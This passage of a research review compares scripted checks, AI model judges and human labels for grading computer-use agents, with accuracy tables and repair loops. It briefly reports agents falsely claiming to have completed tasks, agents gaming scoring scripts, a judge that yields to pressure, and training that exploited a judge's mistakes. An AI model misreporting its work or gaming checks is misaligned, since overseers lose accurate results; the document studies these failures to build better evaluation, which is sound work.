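| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.4 has higher raw accuracy than Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 4.6 has higher balanced accuracy because it recognised far more of the successes, which make up only 30% of the subset. The better choice depends on whether a false pass or a false fail does more harm.

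These results are a good reason not to rely on a model judge alone, but they don't show that scripts would do better. The researchers ran no scripts on the 1,019 runs, and they deliberately included tasks that rules couldn't check. They did compare model judges with the scripts of three existing benchmarks. The best judges agreed with the scripts on close to 90% of mobile runs, somewhat fewer web runs, and roughly three quarters of desktop runs. The researchers attribute the lower desktop agreement to lenient models, but acknowledge that the scripts also contain errors.

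### Newer judges and access to the machine

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported newer measurements in October. Its judge lists the requirements, then searches the recording for evidence on each one. On OSReward's hard subset, it scored 70.4% with Gemini 3 Flash and 73.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 69.7% for Opus 4.8. However, its balanced accuracy with Gemini 3.1 Pro was 69.2%, slightly below that of Opus 4.8. The 73.1% and 69.2% figures together imply that it caught about 79% of the failures but passed only about 59% of the successes. Most of the apparent progress came from being stricter on a set made up mainly of failures. Neither study tested the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon.

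The gains were clearer when the judge could inspect the live computer. Sun and colleagues compared it with a basic model judge and with scripts that a model had written for each task, all using Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives agreement with the official scripts of three benchmarks, covering Android phones, desktop software and scientific software:

| Benchmark | Basic model judge | Model-written script | VeriCUA |
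|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 78.4% | 82.4% | 90.5% |
| OSWorld | 73.4% | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| ScienceBoard | 71.6% | 76.9% | 86.4% |

VeriCUA abstained on 18% to 30% of the runs, which the table counts as fails. Its verdicts on the rest matched the official scripts 89% to 95% of the time. In a separate test on AndroidWorld, the researchers compared a version that could only look at the screen with one that could also run code. Every additional correct verdict from the second version depended on reading a file or an application's stored data. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) reports a similar result. On 516 labelled runs, judges that could query the environment consistently outperformed judges that could not.

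The VeriCUA table counts the official scripts as correct, so it can't show that they are, and a supporter of state checks has to use it with care. In the same table, the model-written scripts were only 2.5 points ahead of the basic judge on OSWorld, even though they read the machine's state. Some of them looked for the state in the wrong place because the model wrote them without first inspecting the application. Scripts written with little effort seem to lose much of the advantage that careful testing gave OpenComputer's scripts.

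The evidence for checking the machine's state is stronger than the evidence for using a fixed script to do it. A model with access to the files can find much of the same evidence as a script. The remaining arguments for a script are practical. It is repeatable, anyone can see which check failed, and it costs almost nothing to rerun. OSReward estimates that a modest reinforcement learning run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Opus 4.8 as the judge.

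### Partial credit and many checkpoints

OSWorld 2.0 is the most developed attempt to keep state checks as the standard for long and varied work. The median task among its 108 takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. XLANG's *OSWorld 2.0* paper (June 2026) explains that a single pass or fail would give the same score to an agent that did nothing and one that missed only the last step. The tasks therefore have an average of 27.25 checkpoints each, and the score is the weighted share of checkpoints that the final state satisfies. The checkpoints have no fixed order, so agents can earn credit by different routes.

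The designers also let the scoring program check more of the outcome. They replaced live websites with 31 of their own, including copies of email, banking and team chat services, and the program can read the data these sites store. Using their own sites also avoids the changing page layouts and blocked visits that broke parts of the original OSWorld.

A model answers yes-or-no questions about matters that code cannot settle, such as whether an email suits its context. These answers supply 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task. In a test on 60 states from 20 tasks, four models agreed with human labels on 93.0% to 98.5% of checkpoints, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. That is far better than the 79% in OpenComputer's comparison, probably because it is easier to answer a narrow question about one result than to judge a whole run. The designers also kept only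 prompts that had proved consistently accurate.

A coding agent writes tests for the checks, two people complete each task independently, and several strong agents attempt it. Reviewers then look for false passes and false fails. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route and the script tests only the waypoints, a driving route would pass. If a strict check would fail an attempt over harmless formatting differences, the designers loosen the check, or reword or drop the task. Separate safety checks test for damage that the task score may miss, such as a leaked password or a corrupted document.

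More checkpoints make it harder for a bad run to pass completely, but they also give a good run more chances to fail. Suppose each of 27 checkpoints wrongly rejected correct work 1% of the time, independently of the others. A flawless run would average 99% in partial credit but fail the strict test, which requires passing every checkpoint, about 24% of the time. An analysis of agent behaviour in the paper suggests this may matter. GPT-5.5 labelled the runs of four agents, and people verified the labels. For each agent, 33 to 46 of the 108 runs showed signs of a possible mismatch between the intended result and what the environment or scoring program recorded. The label also covers problems such as expired sessions, so these figures aren't counts of false fails, but they are high enough to deserve attention.

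Strict and partial scores can also rank agents differently. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, as of December 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 completes more tasks than Claude Opus 5 does at its second-highest effort setting (39.25% against 33.33%) but has a lower partial score (69.56% against 73.11%). Opus 5 at its highest setting leads on both measures, with 44.33% of tasks complete and a partial score of 77.67%.

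Comparisons also depend on which model judges the model-judged part of the score. The original experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge every agent. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a system for running agents on long tasks, used Qwen3.7-Plus both as the agent and as the model inside the scoring program, so the model was judging its own work. Qwen3.7-Plus was also not among the four models that XLANG had checked against human labels.

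## The view that scripts miss real successes and a model should judge the run

One task in WebArena, a benchmark that runs on self-hosted websites, asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent may answer in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The task's script marks this answer wrong because it accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park". Lù and colleagues use the case to illustrate that a script can miss any success its author did not foresee. Researchers who prefer model judges add that most tasks people want done have no script.

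### Tasks that are hard to script

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compiles 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking and GitHub. It lists stable, complete answers for only 22.3% of them, because the other tasks ask for summaries, have too many right answers to list, or depend on changing facts such as flight prices.

Reference solutions also go out of date. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that of 650 tasks drawn at random from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of web tasks, 47% were no longer valid or had obsolete reference solutions.

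Sumyk and Kosovan (2025), in *Are We Done Yet?*, wrote 1,260 tasks for 42 built-in Mac applications and argued that writing a script to check each task would not scale, since even a small interface change can break a script. OSWorld's developers needed two hours per task, and at that rate the scripts would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) also calls state checks infeasible for its varied task set and uses a model judge instead.

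These are good reasons to want another kind of judge, but they don't show that a model is accurate enough. Sumyk and Kosovan's judge, which received only the task and the final screenshot, matched human labels at most 73% of the time. It was still useful, because when it rejected a run, the agent read its explanation and tried again, and success rates rose by an average of 27% in relative terms. Part of that gain may have come just from the second attempt.

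### From scripts to people as the reference

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need a reference label, the verdict they take as correct. In a January 2024 study, He and colleagues had no scripts for most of their tasks, so three annotators judged the runs on 300 tasks and resolved their disagreements. The model judge, GPT-4V, received the task, the agent's answer and some or all of the screenshots. It agreed with the annotators on 75.3% of runs (a kappa of 0.51) when it saw only the last screenshot, and on 85.3% (0.70) when it saw all of them.

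The annotators' agreement with one another was also 0.70, on a version of kappa for more than two raters. He and colleagues concluded that GPT-4V was on a par with a human annotator. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the annotators' agreement was measured before they discussed their differences, while the model was compared with the cleaner labels that came out of the discussion. Changing the judge from GPT-4V to GPT-4o raised the GPT-4V agent's success rate from 57.1% to 63.0%, though GPT-4o's kappa was only slightly higher, at 0.72. Claude 3 Opus ranked its own runs first, while the other two judges ranked them last.

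Three months later, *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several model judges with WebArena's scripts, which are handwritten tests for each of its 812 tasks. The scripts served as the reference, and the judges evaluated the runs of a GPT-4 agent. GPT-4V matched the scripts on 80.6% of runs. The best judge matched them on 82.1%, using one model to describe the final screenshot in words and GPT-4 to reason about the description.

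Because the script's verdict was the reference, every disagreement counted against the model, even if the script was wrong. Pan and colleagues examined 30 disagreements for each judge. For the judges based on GPT-4 and GPT-4V, they attributed about half to faulty reasoning and about 30% to ambiguity in the task or its success criteria. The disagreements caused by ambiguity can't fairly count as errors by the model alone.

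The agreement rates are also less impressive than they look. The agent completed only about 15% of the tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have matched the scripts about 85% of the time, more often than any of the model judges did.

Pan and colleagues also tested their judges on 120 Android tasks, using human verdicts as the reference. One judge agreed with the human verdicts 92.9% of the time, though it had matched WebArena's scripts only 74.4% of the time. The tasks and agents also differed, so the better reference may not explain the whole gap. The standard Android metric at the time compared each action with a recorded human demonstration, and about 36% of the demonstrations Pan and colleagues checked had failed the task.

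Neither study could show whether scripts or models were more accurate, because He et al. had no scripts to compare with their judge and Pan et al. had no human verdicts on the WebArena runs.

### Scripts and models against expert labels

AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues released in April 2025, has all three kinds of verdict. It contains 1,302 runs by four agents, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The 351 tasks come from five benchmarks:

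- WebArena covers shopping, maps, forums and software development.
- VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images.
- AssistantBench sends agents to the open web to find information.
- WorkArena and its harder successor WorkArena++ use ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows.

Six researchers who worked on web agents labelled the runs. They read the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning, and could open the website if the screenshots weren't enough to decide. A second annotator relabelled one agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

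Lù and colleagues set aside 196 runs for development and tested 12 model judges on the other 1,106. The experts had passed 295 of these. The most precise judge used GPT-4o and read the final accessibility tree. The published percentages imply the following counts:

| | Passes given | Real successes among them | False passes | False fails | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 197 | 165 | 32 | 130 | 83.8% | 55.9% |
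| GPT-4o judge | 351 | 245 | 106 | 50 | 69.8% | 83.1% |

The scripts made 162 errors and the model made 156, so each was right about 85% or 86% of the time. But four in five of the scripts' errors were false fails, while two in three of the model's were false passes.

Many of the model judge's false passes came from accepting the agent's account of the run. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart but never ordered it, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed success, and the judge repeated the claim.

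### What the trade costs

Someone measuring progress wants the reported success rate to be close to the true one. Recall and precision have the same numerator, the number of correct passes, so dividing recall by precision leaves all the passes given over the real successes:

reported success rate / true success rate = recall / precision

The true success rate was 26.7%. The scripts reported 17.8%, about 9 points too low, and the GPT-4o judge reported 31.7%, 5 points too high. The ratio of reported to true success is 0.67 for the scripts and 1.19 for the judge. The judge came closer because more of its false successes and missed successes offset each other.

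Each judge's bias varied between agents, which can distort comparisons between them. On WebArena, the model overstated the Qwen agent's success rate by 19 points and the GPT-4o agent's by 8. Both judges put the Qwen agent ahead on that benchmark, although the experts put the GPT-4o agent ahead by 9 points. Across all five benchmarks, the model ranked those two agents correctly and the scripts did not.

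For someone collecting training data, the scripts look better. A common method is to run an agent many times and train on the runs that the judge passes. The scripts would have kept 197 runs, 16% of them failures, while the model would have kept 351, 30% of them failures. Switching from the scripts to the model would have added 80 real successes and 74 failures. Lù and colleagues treat precision as the main measure for this reason.

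Even so, filtering with a flawed judge can be better than not filtering. Pan and colleagues trained an agent for iPhone tasks on the steps that their judge approved, and its successes rose from 8 to 14 out of 52 test tasks. Training on all the steps gave 11. They also studied a method in which the agent retries whenever the judge fails a run. They found, in preliminary results, that wrongly failing a run did more harm than wrongly passing one, because an agent that repeats a finished task nearly always spoils it.

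### Does higher recall mean better measurement?

High recall alone is a poor argument for model judges, because a judge that passed every run in AgentRewardBench would have 100% recall and report a 100% success rate. The evidence that scripts undercount successes is strong, but this study doesn't show that models are more accurate, since the error totals are nearly equal.

Another argument for model judges is that they can detect harm that a script wasn't written to check for. The experts also marked 72 runs in which unnecessary actions could have had unintended side effects. The GPT-4o judge caught 66 of these, but it flagged roughly 860 of the 1,106 runs in total, more than three quarters, so its warnings are of little use.

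The scripts' low recall also varies a great deal between benchmarks. In this table, "model" is the same GPT-4o judge, and the run and error counts again follow from the published percentages:

| Benchmark | Runs | Real successes | Script precision / recall | Model precision / recall | Script errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 310 | 119 | 79.0% / 53.8% | 70.2% / 89.1% | 72 | 58 |
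| VisualWebArena | 276 | 79 | 85.2% / 58.2% | 63.0% / 86.1% | 41 | 51 |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 52 | 83.3% / 38.5% | 63.0% / 55.8% | 36 | 40 |
| WorkArena | 64 | 37 | 100% / 91.9% | 94.6% / 94.6% | 3 | 4 |
| AssistantBench | 108 | 8 | 25.0% / 12.5% | 77.8% / 87.5% | 10 | 3 |

WebArena and VisualWebArena account for 88 of the scripts' 130 false fails. On WorkArena, the scripts missed only 3 of 37 successes and gave no false passes. The model made fewer errors than the scripts on only two benchmarks, and one of those, AssistantBench, had just eight real successes. None of the five benchmarks covers desktop software, so the scripts' 55.9% recall is weak evidence about carefully tested desktop scripts like those in OpenComputer, which matched human verdicts on 94% of runs.

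The expert labels may also be too generous. A reviewer for *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* rejected 8 of 30 sampled runs that the experts had passed. If this pattern holds generally, some of the scripts' apparently false fails were correct, and some of the model's apparently correct passes were wrong.

Supporters of model judges have two good replies. The first is that scripts also miss successes outside this study. In AgentRewardBench, 130 of the scripts' 909 failure verdicts (14.3%) were wrong. The July 2026 audit in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* used newer judges and human checks and found almost the same share, 15.3%.

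The other reply is that model judges have improved. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a July experiment in which a judge based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assessed about 1,000 runs and disagreed with the scripts on 71. People who rechecked those runs without knowing which judge had given which verdict sided with the model more often than with the scripts. If the recheck was right, the model made fewer errors overall. OpenComputer found the reverse, but it used tasks that code could check, and its developers had already repaired the scripts.

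### Making the judge stricter

If model judges' main fault is false passes, the natural remedy is a judge that requires more evidence. Xue and colleagues built one, called WebJudge, after finding that WebVoyager's judge did much worse on newer agents. With GPT-4o as the model, WebVoyager's judge agreed with people on only 73.9% of runs across five agents and 300 new tasks. One main cause of the disagreement was that it read the agent's final answer, which often contained made-up claims.

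WebJudge first lists the task's key requirements, then rates each screenshot for relevance and keeps the useful ones. It bases its verdict on the requirements, those screenshots and the agent's actions, and ignores the final answer. With o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, its verdicts matched human judgments on 85.7% of runs.

On AgentRewardBench, the same judge reached a precision of 82.0%, close to the scripts' 83.8%, but it also underestimated success about as much as the scripts did. The Claude agent's success rate on WebArena was 55.1% according to experts, 30.8% according to the scripts and 33.3% according to WebJudge. Across three of the benchmarks, WebJudge's success rates were off by an average of 10.5 points, compared with 9.8 for the scripts. A version that used GPT-4o had a lower precision, 73.7%, but was off by only 5.9 points.

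Later designs add strictness in other ways:

- *OS-Themis* (2026) instructs its judge to reject a run if any required detail lacks proof, or if a later action undoes an earlier success.
- *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the judge explicit success conditions for each task before it scores the run.
- *SEAgent* (2025) trains a judge to reason through all the screenshots in order. The training runs came only from Chrome, but the judge also worked on other software.
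- *VeriCUA* trains its judge with rewards for correct verdicts, and lets it send a second model to inspect the computer when the evidence is unclear.

Developers also have more material for training such judges. *OSReward* came with 100,000 judgments with written reasoning. These were labelled without new human annotation, so a judge trained on them could reproduce labelling errors.

By November 2026, the pattern on AgentRewardBench had reversed. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus, and found that the judges that write out a verdict had a precision of 77% to 89% but a recall of only 35% to 65%, similar to the scripts' results from 2025. OSReward had found model judges lenient four months earlier, on different runs and with different prompts, so model judges are not always lenient.

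The same experiments included decision models, which return a score that the developer turns into a verdict by choosing a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, they ranged from strict to lenient:

| Decision model | Precision | Recall | Reported rate / true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 87.5% | 53.3% | 0.61 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 77.4% | 70.7% | 0.91 |
| Kev-4B | 65.3% | 88.0% | 1.35 |

The last column applies the ratio of recall to precision. Jev 1.14 would understate an agent's success rate more than the 2025 scripts did, and Kev-4B would overstate it more than the GPT-4o judge did.

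Raising the threshold removes false passes but adds false fails, so a stricter judge isn't necessarily better at telling successes from failures. AUROC measures that ability directly, as the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. Pplx-decider 1.2 scored 0.921, statistically level with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus, and Jev 1.14 scored 0.895. The gap between Pplx-decider and Jev is much smaller than their precision and recall suggest, because much of the difference in those figures comes from where the threshold falls.

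A developer who wants clean training data can therefore set a high threshold. A developer who wants an accurate success rate needs the threshold where precision equals recall, because false passes and false fails are then equal in number and cancel out. Finding that threshold requires a set of runs with known verdicts. The right threshold for one agent may also be wrong for another that succeeds more often or fails in less obvious ways.

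## The view that each judge should be used to repair the other

OpenComputer's scripts matched human verdicts more often than its model judge did, but much of that lead came from repairs prompted by a model's verdicts. Engineers who work this way find the cause of each disagreement between the judges and fix it, rather than trying to settle which judge to trust in general.

The problem may lie outside both judges. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft project that builds imitation web applications for training agents. The project treats every score as a joint test of the agent, the application, the task and the grader. In its team chat application, the grader no longer matched the data, and realigning it raised the share of gradable tasks from 34% to 99%. In its lodging site, a faulty guest-count control stopped correct bookings from registering. Two good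 judges would have agreed that those bookings failed, so comparing their verdicts would not have exposed the fault.

### From a disagreement to a repaired script

*OpenComputer* has the most fully described repair loop for desktop software. It starts once the scripts for an application have passed their own tests, and it has six steps:

1. The system generates about 15 easy or medium tasks for the application. A strong agent should be able to complete them, so a failure verdict is a reason to look at the script.
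2. The agent attempts each task, and the system stores the trajectory and the final state of the desktop.
3. A model reads the trajectory, the screenshots and the final state, and gives a verdict on each criterion. The script separately checks the same final state.
4. A comparison step lines up the two sets of verdicts and attributes each disagreement either to a real failure by the agent or to a fault in the script. It discards the agent failures.
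5. The system edits the checking code, the commands that read the application's state, or their documentation. It may not change the recorded run, the task or the expected outcome.
6. The revised script runs again on the stored state. The cycle repeats until the script agrees with the model on the disputed criteria or the repair budget runs out.

Separate verdicts for each criterion matter because two judges can mark the same run as failed for different reasons. Comparing only their overall verdicts would count that as agreement and miss any fault in either judge.

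In one example, the task was to import three images into darktable, a program for managing photographs, create a tag called batch_processed, attach it to all three, and rate them one, three and five stars. An agent built on the model Kimi K2.6 finished in 53 steps. The model judge found all ten criteria satisfied, but the script found only six. The four it marked as failed were that the tag existed and that each of the three images had it.

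All four failures occurred because the script looked for tag names in a database file called library.db. Darktable stored them in a second file, data.db, and kept only the links between images and tags in library.db. Each query ended in a missing-table error, which the script counted as a failed check. The repair pointed the tag check to data.db, rewrote the image check to combine the two files, and corrected the documentation. The script then marked all ten criteria as passed on the stored state. A script that reported crashed queries separately from missing tags would have exposed this fault without a second judge.

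In a test of the loop on 450 calibration runs, the two judges disagreed on at least one criterion in 159. The comparison attributed the disagreement to the script in 76 of these, and the loop repaired 68: 47 in one round, 15 in two and 6 in three. The system recorded each failed assumption as a lesson for later scripts.

*OpenComputer* repaired only the scripts, because it uses the model just for debugging and reserves the final score for the scripts. If the comparison was right about the other 83 runs, the model misjudged something in them, and those runs could have helped improve its prompt or the evidence it was given.

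### Repairing the model and the rubric

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, repairs both the scripted checks and the model judge. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain that professionals first write a rubric for each office task. Developers then write a scripted check for every item that code can decide accurately, and a model judges the rest. Counts and format requirements suit code because the score has to be reproducible. When the company's model judge scored three identical copies of one document, it gave them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the script gave all three the same score.

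The converted checks agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed, and people settled the disagreements by hand. That figure is good evidence that the checks are not too strict, but it is little evidence about whether they are too lenient, because a lenient check's mistakes would be among the items that the judge had failed.

The model judge's own fault became apparent when it gave only 0.5 to a financial memo known to be perfect. The program that prepared documents for the judge had extracted the text and tables but dropped the charts. The judge had marked the chart items correct even though it wrote that it could not verify them. After the developers added a vision model to read the charts, the perfect memo scored 0.98. The repaired judge also caught a chart bar with the wrong sign in another model's work and lowered that work's score to 0.35.

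Sometimes the judges disagree because of how the task or rubric is worded. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, compares experts' scores for finished documents with the script's scores, item by item. Its developers correct the code if it contains a bug, rewrite the rubric if it is ambiguous, and extend the script if the agent found another valid way to do the task. If they edited only the script when the rubric was ambiguous, they would hide the ambiguity instead of removing it.

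### Teaching the script the model's mistakes

OpenComputer's loop ends when the script's verdict matches the model's, so the main danger is that the model may be wrong. For example, the script might correctly fail the agent that typed "alpha beta" into one spreadsheet cell instead of two, while the model passes it and the comparison attributes the error to the script. Editing the script to accept both words in either cell would end the disagreement, but every later agent that made the same mistake would pass, and a cross-check would no longer flag it. Since model judges have more often been too lenient than too strict, such repairs would tend to loosen scripts.

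Repetition makes the problem worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which one model rated the quality of code from 1 to 5 and a second model rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to human ones. In an early prototype, the rewriting broke the judge, and every rating became 3. The measured error still fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's original scattered 4s and 5s. The paper argues that an optimisation loop selects for a judge's errors instead of averaging them out. It recommends that no component both propose and apply a change, or both judge and act.

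*PROBE* (2026) found a similar pattern when it trained a model to provoke policy violations by tool-using agents. During training, the number of cases that a model judge flagged as an agent changing data without the user's confirmation rose from 133 to 302. A fixed rule that checked for the same violation confirmed none of them, so the model had learned more ways to trigger the judge's mistake.

Holding the run fixed, as *OpenComputer* does, gives some protection because the loop can't reach agreement by making the task easier or rerunning the agent. Any change in the verdict must come from the edited code. Pandya and colleagues allow edits to the task and the application, so they count any repair that reduces what a task requires as a step backwards. They also undo repairs that break something else. Neither approach would prevent the spreadsheet mistake, because there the run and the task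 stay the same and only the script gets worse.

Cases with known answers would prevent it, because the correct verdict doesn't come from the model. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which generates tasks for training computer-use agents, tests each script e on three kinds of state:

e(s₀) = 0, e(s⁺) = 1, e(s⁻) < 1

Here s₀ is the untouched starting state, s⁺ is a correct result, and s⁻ is any of several deliberately wrong results. A spreadsheet with both words in one cell would be a good s⁻, because the loosened script would give it full marks and so fail the test. After each repair, the system generates new correct and wrong states, which makes it harder to fit the script to the earlier states. It discards the task if the script still fails after two repairs.

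It is essential to test checks on wrong results as well as right ones. Shi and colleagues at Scale AI had coding models write 603 scripts, all of which gave the reference answer full marks. The team then corrupted the most important number in the finished document for 38 tasks, and none of the 38 scripts failed the corrupted version. Twenty-five still gave it a perfect score. The other 13 caught the error on one item, but the total score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7% because it averaged many items. Scale AI now tests each converted check on a defective result before using it. The team also recommends failing the whole document for an error in a central fact, however many other items are right.

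Judges also need to be tested on correct results. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests scripts written by AI agents, describes one that rejected all nine valid solutions to a task because its list of permitted actions left out a harmless lookup of a customer's dispute history. The agent had never confirmed that a complete correct solution would pass. The benchmark also tests its own test cases by changing one check in a reference script. If no case then gets a different verdict, the cases are too weak to detect the change.

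A loop can also overfit to the tasks it practises on. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Veritas*, a system that writes scripts for agent tasks. They keep a change to the system only if it improves agreement with the benchmark's official verdicts on a separate set of tasks. They kept only four changes over 32 rounds. The official verdicts had themselves been checked, and people had examined every case in which a verdict contradicted the intended answer.

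Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, test the model that helps direct the repairs. Their system collects six runs of each new task and scores them with a script, a model that reads the record of the run, and a model agent that inspects the computer before and after the run. If the three judges disagree on any run, the system revises the script and the rubric. The untouched starting state must also be scored as a failure.

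In a further test, a fresh session of the agent judge evaluates the run without being told the earlier verdict. The system then tells the judge that an independent audit reached the opposite conclusion. If the judge defends its verdict with evidence, the task passes. If it gives in and edits the script, the task fails and the system reverses the edit. This test catches a judge that yields to pressure, but a judge that is confidently wrong would pass.

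To measure what each safeguard contributes, Wang and colleagues removed one at a time and trained a small model on the resulting tasks. With all the safeguards in place, the model's average success rate across four benchmarks was 31.9%. It fell to 22.6% without the agreement requirement and to 27.9% without the false-audit test. But on the OSWorld tasks alone, the success rate rose from 17.2% to 19.6% without the agreement requirement and to 24.1% without the false-audit test. The averages support the safeguards, but they measure how useful the tasks are for training, which is only indirect evidence that the scripts are correct.

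People can check the attribution directly. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reviewers examined all 371 disagreements between its scripts and its model judge, along with 86 randomly chosen agreements. The reviewers saw the judge's reasoning before deciding, so they may have deferred to it. Shi and colleagues also have people settle disagreements, whereas *OpenComputer* uses an automated comparison for the attribution and human labels to evaluate the finished scripts. The scripts agreed with those labels more often after the repairs, so the repairs improved the scripts overall, though they could have made a few worse.

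### Two model judges that must both pass a run

Suh and colleagues use a pair of judges to repair the program that carries out a task. Their system turns an agent's recorded attempt into a reusable program of clicks and commands, runs it, and has a coding model rewrite it when a run fails. Neither judge sees the benchmark's script.

One judge inspects the computer after the run. It receives only the task and any submitted answer, and it can read files, query databases and run read-only shell commands. It returns success or failure, or abstains. A preliminary check skips this judge if the saved state can't show whether the task succeeded.

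The other judge follows the agent's steps. For each step, an observer model describes what changed on the screen or what a command returned. It is not given the task or the purpose of the step, because an observer told that the agent meant to save a file may report that it saved one even if it didn't. Another model then reads the task, the program and all the descriptions, gives a verdict, and names the first step that went wrong. The report to the coding model keeps observations separate from verdicts and includes a warning that the verdicts can be wrong.

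A run passes only if every judge that applies passes it. The paper's appendix refers readers to an ablation of the two judges, but the analysis there measures how well their combined verdict agrees with the benchmark's scripts, and how well each judge separately agrees with an annotator's labels on the sample of 19 rejected runs. No experiment removes one judge, so each judge's contribution to the repairs is unknown.

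The combined verdict was strict across two benchmarks and two agent models. The judges rejected 69% to 94% of unreliable programs but accepted only 11% to 40% of reliable ones, which were those that succeeded in all three final runs. Part of this strictness probably comes from requiring every run in a round, up to five, to pass. If the judges had an independent 80% chance of passing each correct run, a flawless program would pass all five only 33% of the time.

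Strict judging did not guarantee that accepted programs were good. In one setting, ScienceBoard with GPT-5.6 Terra, only 42% of the accepted programs were reliable, because the judges had rejected so many good ones. Suh and colleagues conclude that the strictness raised the cost of building programs without making them less reliable. In a later experiment, where one program had to work through a series of task variants, they used only the judge that inspects the computer, because a more lenient verdict suited a chain of dependent stages.

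### What to do with a run still in dispute

Repairs take time, and some disagreements survive them. The invented CSV export example, with 200 runs and an estimated true success rate of 53%, shows how much the rule for disputed runs matters:

| Rule | Runs passed | False passes | False fails | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script alone | 100 | 10.5 | 17 | 50% |
| Model alone | 120 | 22.5 | 9 | 60% |
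| Both must pass | 90 | 4.5 | 21 | 45% |
| Either may pass | 130 | 28.5 | 5 | 65% |
| Leave disputed runs unscored | 90 of 160 | 4.5 | 5 | 56% |
| Send disputed runs to a person | 106 | 4.5 | 5 | 53% |

Requiring both judges to pass a run works well for selecting training data, where a false pass teaches the agent a mistake. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check for terminal tasks, in which a model re-examines successful runs for signs that the agent gamed the script or that the environment was broken. The same rule is a poor way to measure progress. In the table, it makes fewer errors than the script alone, but the success rate it gives is further from the true rate because nearly all its errors are false fails.

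Counting a task as a success when either judge passes it has the opposite bias, toward overcounting successes. This rule could suit an agent that retries after every failure verdict, since repeating a finished task often spoils the result.

Abstaining on disputed runs can bias the reported success rate. Only 16 of the 40 disputed runs in the example were real successes, so leaving them out raises the rate to 56%. Developers also have to decide how to treat a run when one judge abstains and the other gives a verdict. Suh and colleagues count the abstention as a failure in their algorithm, but in their appendix they write that the decision falls back to the judge that follows the steps.

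If the reviewer is always right, sending disputed runs to a person gives the best result in the table, but it requires 40 reviews. The 9.5 errors that the judges share would remain.

A developer can also choose the rule according to the requirement. Zhang and colleagues judge a requirement by the computer's state whenever the state bears on it, because an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without doing so. Their scripts use the trajectory only for what the state can't show, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation first. If no evidence can settle a requirement, the script marks it unchecked. *OS-Helix* (2026), a system for training agents that combine clicking with code, keeps the scores from rules and models separate and uses only tasks with rule-based scoring for reinforcement learning. Keeping the scores separate lets a developer investigate disagreements later.

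Developers building a set of tasks can drop the disputed ones. Wang and colleagues reject a task that still fails any of their tests after two rounds of revision, and they accept 53% of candidates. Pandya and colleagues prefer to repair unclear cases before training on them, reasoning that withholding a task does less harm than teaching the wrong lesson. Dropping tasks is riskier for a benchmark, because the tasks judges keep disagreeing on may be the ones that have several valid outcomes or whose results are hard to inspect.

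## The view that human labels must anchor any comparison

A repair loop can bring a script and a model into complete agreement and leave both wrong. Sun and colleagues describe a run in which the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two automated judges passed the run, and only a third judge, which read the device's media store, caught the mistake. The media store shows how many clips there are, but not whether someone who asked for one video would be happy with three.

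Researchers who want human labels behind every comparison argue that success depends on what a person wanted, which agreement between two programs can't establish. Adding more models doesn't remove the need for people because, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* points out, someone has to validate each additional judge. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, a Microsoft paper, defines a judge's quality as its agreement with human verdicts.

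The argument is sound, but people disagree about runs too. A developer needs to know how much weight their labels can bear.

### How often people agree

Four studies had people label the same runs independently:

| Labels | Runs | Agreement between two labellers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | One agent's WebArena runs | 89.3% | about 0.78 (estimated) |
| *OSReward* | 1,128 runs on four platforms | 83.3% | at most about 0.67 (estimated) |
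| CUAVerifierBench, Microsoft | 103 web runs | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| July 2026 audit | 104 recorded failures, mostly hard to judge | 85.6% | 0.59 |

The AgentRewardBench estimate assumes that both annotators passed about 42% of the runs, as the experts did on the test tasks. The estimate covers only one agent on one benchmark, so it is weak evidence about the other labels in that collection.

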